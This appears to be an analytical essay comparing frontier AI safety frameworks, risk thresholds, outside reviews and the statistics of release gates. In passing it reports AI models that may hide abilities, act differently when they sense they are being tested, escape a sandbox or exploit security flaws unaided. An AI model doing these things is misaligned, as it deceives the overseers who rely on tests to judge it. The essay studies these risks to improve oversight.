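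The national dashboard had less influence on officials, at least in its early years. The political scientists Ian Bache and Louise Reardon interviewed people involved in the British programme and concluded in 2013 that well-being was on the political agenda but had not yet changed policy decisively, partly because nobody had settled which policies should follow from it. BRAINPOoL, an EU-funded project that worked with possible users of such indicators across Europe, reported in 2014 that departments tend to pursue their own goals, while well-being spans all of them. A dashboard can show officials that life satisfaction has fallen in a region without showing which programme would raise it.

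### From a scorecard to two thresholds

AI developers' frameworks go further than these budget laws because they state in advance what the developer must do if a model gets certain results. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, came close to a set of pure gates. OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The highest of the four ratings became the overall rating. OpenAI could release a model only if its overall rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that rating was high or lower. Low ratings in three categories could not make up for a high one in the fourth, just as model A's three scores of 90 could not raise its minimum above 30.

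OpenAI dropped the scorecard in April 2025, along with the persuasion category. The revised framework it published that month tracks capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds for each. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as enough to open unprecedented new ones. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

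The word "sufficiently" leaves most of the decision to judgement. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's management has the final say, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Crossing a threshold in this framework therefore requires managers to decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, but doesn't determine what they decide.

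The 2025 framework also left a gap at the top of its scale. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model. That became urgent when GPT-6 Astra reached this level in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had reported that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing it needed. A developer that works out its response only when a model reaches the threshold has to decide how much safety is enough while under pressure to release a finished product.

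### Ratings backed by a written argument

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of an Anthropic system card. Anthropic now also publishes regular risk reports that cover all its models, including some it has not released.

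Anthropic still uses several thresholds in its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5. It distinguishes CB-1, the ability to help make known chemical or biological weapons, from CB-2, the ability to help develop new ones, and treated the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2. For AI research, it considered whether the model could substitute for Anthropic's own scientists and engineers, and whether AI had produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

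Misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, gets a verbal rating supported by a long argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that known misalignment would do little expected harm, and that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely. Other claims concern misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the monitoring and security that would limit the damage, and the possibility that somebody deliberately engineered a model to misbehave. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the report treats its other two subjects, automated research and chemical and biological weapons, less formally.

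A reader can find the weak points in such an argument, which is its main advantage over a score. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe, hidden and pervasive misalignment, so most of the reassurance has to come from the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with four pieces of evidence, including experience with earlier models and its alignment tests. From each piece alone, it concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they justify "very unlikely" only if they are reasonably independent, and they may not be, because a model that could fool this year's tests might also have fooled last year's.

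The August report raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. No test score had crossed a threshold, so a rule based only on scores might have left the rating unchanged.

The report also described a gap in the coverage of Anthropic's filters, which are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. No benchmark would reveal this gap, because an evaluator who tested the filters in that period could still have given them an excellent score.

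### Google DeepMind and the European code

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment. The company runs early-warning tests with alert thresholds set below these levels so that it has time to prepare. Before it widely releases a model that has reached a level, the company has to make a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

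The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, the Code lists four risks that every signatory must assess. The developer defines measurable tiers for each risk, with a safety margin, and may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must also send a report on the model to the European Commission's AI Office and, in most cases, use independent evaluators.

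| Framework | What it covers | What crossing a threshold requires | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber, AI self-improvement | Sufficient safeguards before release (High) or also during development (Critical) | Management, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misalignment (rated without a threshold) | Stronger safeguards and a revised risk assessment | Company leadership |
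| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyber, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | A safety case before wide release | Internal councils and executives |
| EU code | Weapons, cyber, manipulation, loss of control | More safeguards, or no release, until the risk is acceptable | The developer, with the AI Office able to enforce the law |

Only the European code, of the four, is backed by a public authority. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the developer still chooses the tiers and the criteria for an acceptable risk. The AI Office can challenge a weak choice, though it will usually know less about the model than the company does.

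### How Claude Mythos 5.2 got its ratings

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 shows how these judgements work in practice. To assess the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic had experts use the model on difficult research problems. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another involved rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Thirteen participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare earths scenario believed they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for submissions produced with Opus 5.5.

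Anthropic did not treat the CB-2 threshold as triggered, although these results alone might suggest that the model had crossed it. No submission scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but a poor judge of which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

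Mowshowitz agreed with that decision but again could not tell what result would have changed it. Saving people 15 days of work is a large effect, and 3 out of 10 is a low score, but Anthropic had not announced how it would weigh one against the other. If the next model saves 25 days and scores 5, readers will again have to wait for Anthropic to interpret the figures.

Anthropic kept the misalignment rating at "low", and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed. The evidence for that rating is harder to interpret because the model's awareness of being tested seemed to influence its behavior in 43% of the automated audit's transcripts, and the card says little about how much this changed the results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this objection. Mowshowitz disagreed outright with a third decision, that AI was not yet speeding up Anthropic's research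 enough to cross the threshold for automated research.

According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic again split the release between Fable, which is open to everyone, and the less restricted Mythos, which organisations working in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply to use. Restricting access this way is often a better response to a dangerous ability than releasing a model to everyone or to no one, since a vaccine laboratory and an anonymous user present very different risks.

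### METR and the factor of two

METR has reviewed Anthropic's case on automated research twice. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, such as METR's own tests.

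The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July 2026. The reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that METR put the acceleration of AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. Anthropic's September card used a factor of 2 and found no sustained acceleration of that size.

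If the estimate is 1.9 but the true figure could be as high as 3, Anthropic cannot prove that it is under a threshold of 2, and METR cannot prove that Anthropic is over it. A threshold therefore needs a rule about who has the burden of proof, as well as a number. For an early warning, as for a decline on a safety test, the burden should fall on the developer, because a false alarm leads only to some preparation that the developer will probably need later anyway.

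Anthropic also lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes in its August report. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but it should apply the old and new versions to the same models and publish both results, as it should when it replaces a test.

The terms of outside reviews have varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions. For the November review of automated research, METR saw extensive additional data. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. OpenAI has begun a similar programme, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces on-site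 work by METR and three other organisations, with dispute-resolution procedures and cooling-off periods to limit conflicts of interest.

These reviews are valuable, but most come late. METR published its view of the July models in November, after Anthropic had released several newer ones. Reviewers who finish after the release decision can only correct the record.

### Thresholds without numbers

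The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades developers twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. The reviewers found that company frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority". At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could halt a release if the executives wanted to go ahead. xAI has no procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a deployment decision.

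The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line. Some of these companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This is understandable in a race, but it means a rival's conduct can change how a company responds to a test result.

The index uses evidence up to 3 June, so it predates Anthropic's August report and OpenAI's embedded assessors. Its criticism of missing numbers still seems right for CB-2. But the dispute over automated research shows that a number is not enough, because Anthropic and METR could disagree about whether the company had reached a threshold of 2. The developer also has to specify how it will measure the quantity, how much uncertainty it will accept and whose estimate counts. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues more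 broadly that companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, so auditors have little to check.

### What twenty gates cost

Given these problems, a developer might want to attach a numerical gate to every safety test. The difficulty is that each gate will sometimes stop a safe model by chance. Suppose that there are 20 independent gates and that a safe model has a 5% chance of failing each one. The chance that it fails at least one is

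$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The developer would hold back nearly two thirds of its safe models. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.25% at each gate brings the total down to about 5%:

$$1 - 0.9975^{20} \approx 0.05$$

But to get fewer false alarms from the same test, the evaluator has to set a more lenient pass mark, which lets through more of the dangerous models. Suppose test results follow a normal distribution and a dangerous model's true result on one test is three standard errors worse than a safe model's. The dangerous model then passes 9% of the time if the false alarm rate is 5%, and 42% of the time if the rate is 0.25%.

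| Rule at each gate | Chance that 20 gates stop a safe model | Chance that the relevant gate misses the dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| One run, 5% false alarms | 64% | 9% |
| One run, 0.25% false alarms | 5% | 42% |
| One run with about twice as many questions, 0.25% false alarms | 5% | 9% |
| Rerun after a failure, and stop only if both runs fail at 5% | 5% | 17% |

Doubling the number of questions on all 20 tests gives the best result in the table, but it takes much more testing than rerunning only the failed tests, because a safe model fails just one of the 20 on average. A safe model fails the same test twice with probability 0.05 × 0.05, the same 0.25%. The evaluator has to set the number of reruns in advance, or a developer could keep rerunning a test until its model passed. A rerun also can't help if the test itself is flawed.

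In the first row, one of the other 19 gates would often stop the dangerous model by accident. That offers little protection, because investigators would find nothing wrong at that gate and let the model proceed. Frequent false alarms also do harm, because managers will get used to overriding an alarm if two thirds of safe models set it off.

The calculation so far assumes that the gates are independent. Real safety tests often overlap, as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench do, so a safe model that fails one by chance is more likely to fail others. With the same 5% rate at each gate, a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of results reduces the chance of stopping a safe model from 64% to about 34%. A correlation of 0.9 reduces it to about 14%. At a correlation of 1, the 20 gates behave like a single gate, and the chance is 5%.

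This makes overlapping gates less of a burden, but they also protect less. If 20 tests rely on the same AI judge and the judge misses a certain kind of harmful answer, a dangerous model can pass all of them. An evaluator who assumed the tests were independent would be far too confident in that result. It makes more sense to use a few gates that test different things in different ways, and to put the resources saved into making each one more precise.

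### Why averages suit welfare better

Averages work fairly well for national well-being because much of what they describe is spread across many people. If life satisfaction falls by 0.1 points for everyone in a country, the average falls by 0.1, and if it falls that much for only half of them, the average falls by 0.05. The average therefore changes roughly in proportion to the harm, and a government that notices a fall can often respond in the next budget.

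Catastrophic misuse of AI is different. If a model answers a billion requests and one answer helps somebody start an epidemic, the share of harmless answers falls by one billionth, which no dashboard would show. A test of ordinary requests could not measure the risk beforehand either. Suppose one model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that kills a million people, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The expected number of deaths is 10 for the first and 1,000 for the second, but both models would almost certainly get through a 300-question test without incident.

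Evaluators therefore have to test for the conditions that would make a disaster possible, such as whether the model could guide someone through making a pathogen and whether an attacker could get past its safeguards. The gates should cover these conditions, which are much easier to observe than the disaster itself.

The size of the possible harm also affects how cautious a gate should be. Let $p$ be the chance that a model is dangerous after the evaluators have seen its results, $H$ the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and $D$ the cost of holding back a safe one. Holding the model back is better on average if

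$$pH > (1-p)D, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{D}{D+H}$$

If the harm from a dangerous model ($H$) is 1,000 times the harm from a delay ($D$), a developer should hold back a model that has even a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. Most of the models held back under this rule will turn out to be safe. People will disagree about $H$ and $D$, and a long delay can also do harm, for example by holding up medical research. But a developer that treats an unproven danger as no danger is in effect assuming that $H$ and $D$ are similar.

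Well-being statisticians face a similar problem. The UN group warns of a "sustainability mirage", in which an overall total hides the destruction of natural resources because growing wealth offsets it. The group therefore wants separate indicators for planetary boundaries, the environmental limits beyond which damage may be irreparable.

### A procedure for the decision

A developer could combine gates, a dashboard and a written argument as follows.

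1. Before the final tests, the developer names the person who will make the decision and a second person, outside the product team, who can stop a release. It publishes the gates, with a pass mark, a measurement method and a number of permitted reruns for each.
2. Evaluators run the gates on the strongest version of the model they can produce, and then on the version with safeguards that customers would get. A model that fails twice stays back, or goes only to users for whom that failure does not matter.
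3. The decision-maker looks at the rest of the dashboard, with one line for each domain. Strengths can offset weaknesses here.
4. The developer writes an argument for its decision, and outside reviewers with access to the underlying evidence respond before the release.
5. The decision-maker signs the decision, publishes the reasons and any dissent, and states what would reopen it.

Five or six gates are probably enough. Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and resistance to attacks on the safeguards are obvious candidates. Excessive refusals, weak performance in some languages and mediocre coding belong on the dashboard, because the developer can fix them after release and a reasonable customer might accept them in exchange for something else.

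Some gates can't rest on a single clear measurement. For CB-2, Anthropic could have announced beforehand that it would treat the threshold as crossed if, to use made-up figures, two expert teams produced plans that scored at least 5 out of 10 for feasibility. It could still have acted on lower scores, but to release the model despite scores that met the rule, it would have had to explain publicly why the rule was wrong.

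The written argument should include facts that don't fit into a table, such as filters that were not running, a sandbox escape or a change in how a threshold is defined. It should also state which evidence the conclusion depends on and what result would have reversed it. Reviewers should see the argument early enough for their objections to affect the decision.

The chief executive is the natural person to make the release decision, but is also under the most pressure to release. Somebody else therefore needs the power to stop a release, and the company should not be able to override a gate quietly. If it does override one, the chief executive and the person with the power to stop the release should both sign the explanation.

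The same procedure has to apply before a developer uses a powerful model widely inside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release the model it calls Model 2, so a procedure covering only public releases would not have applied to it. Yet Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.
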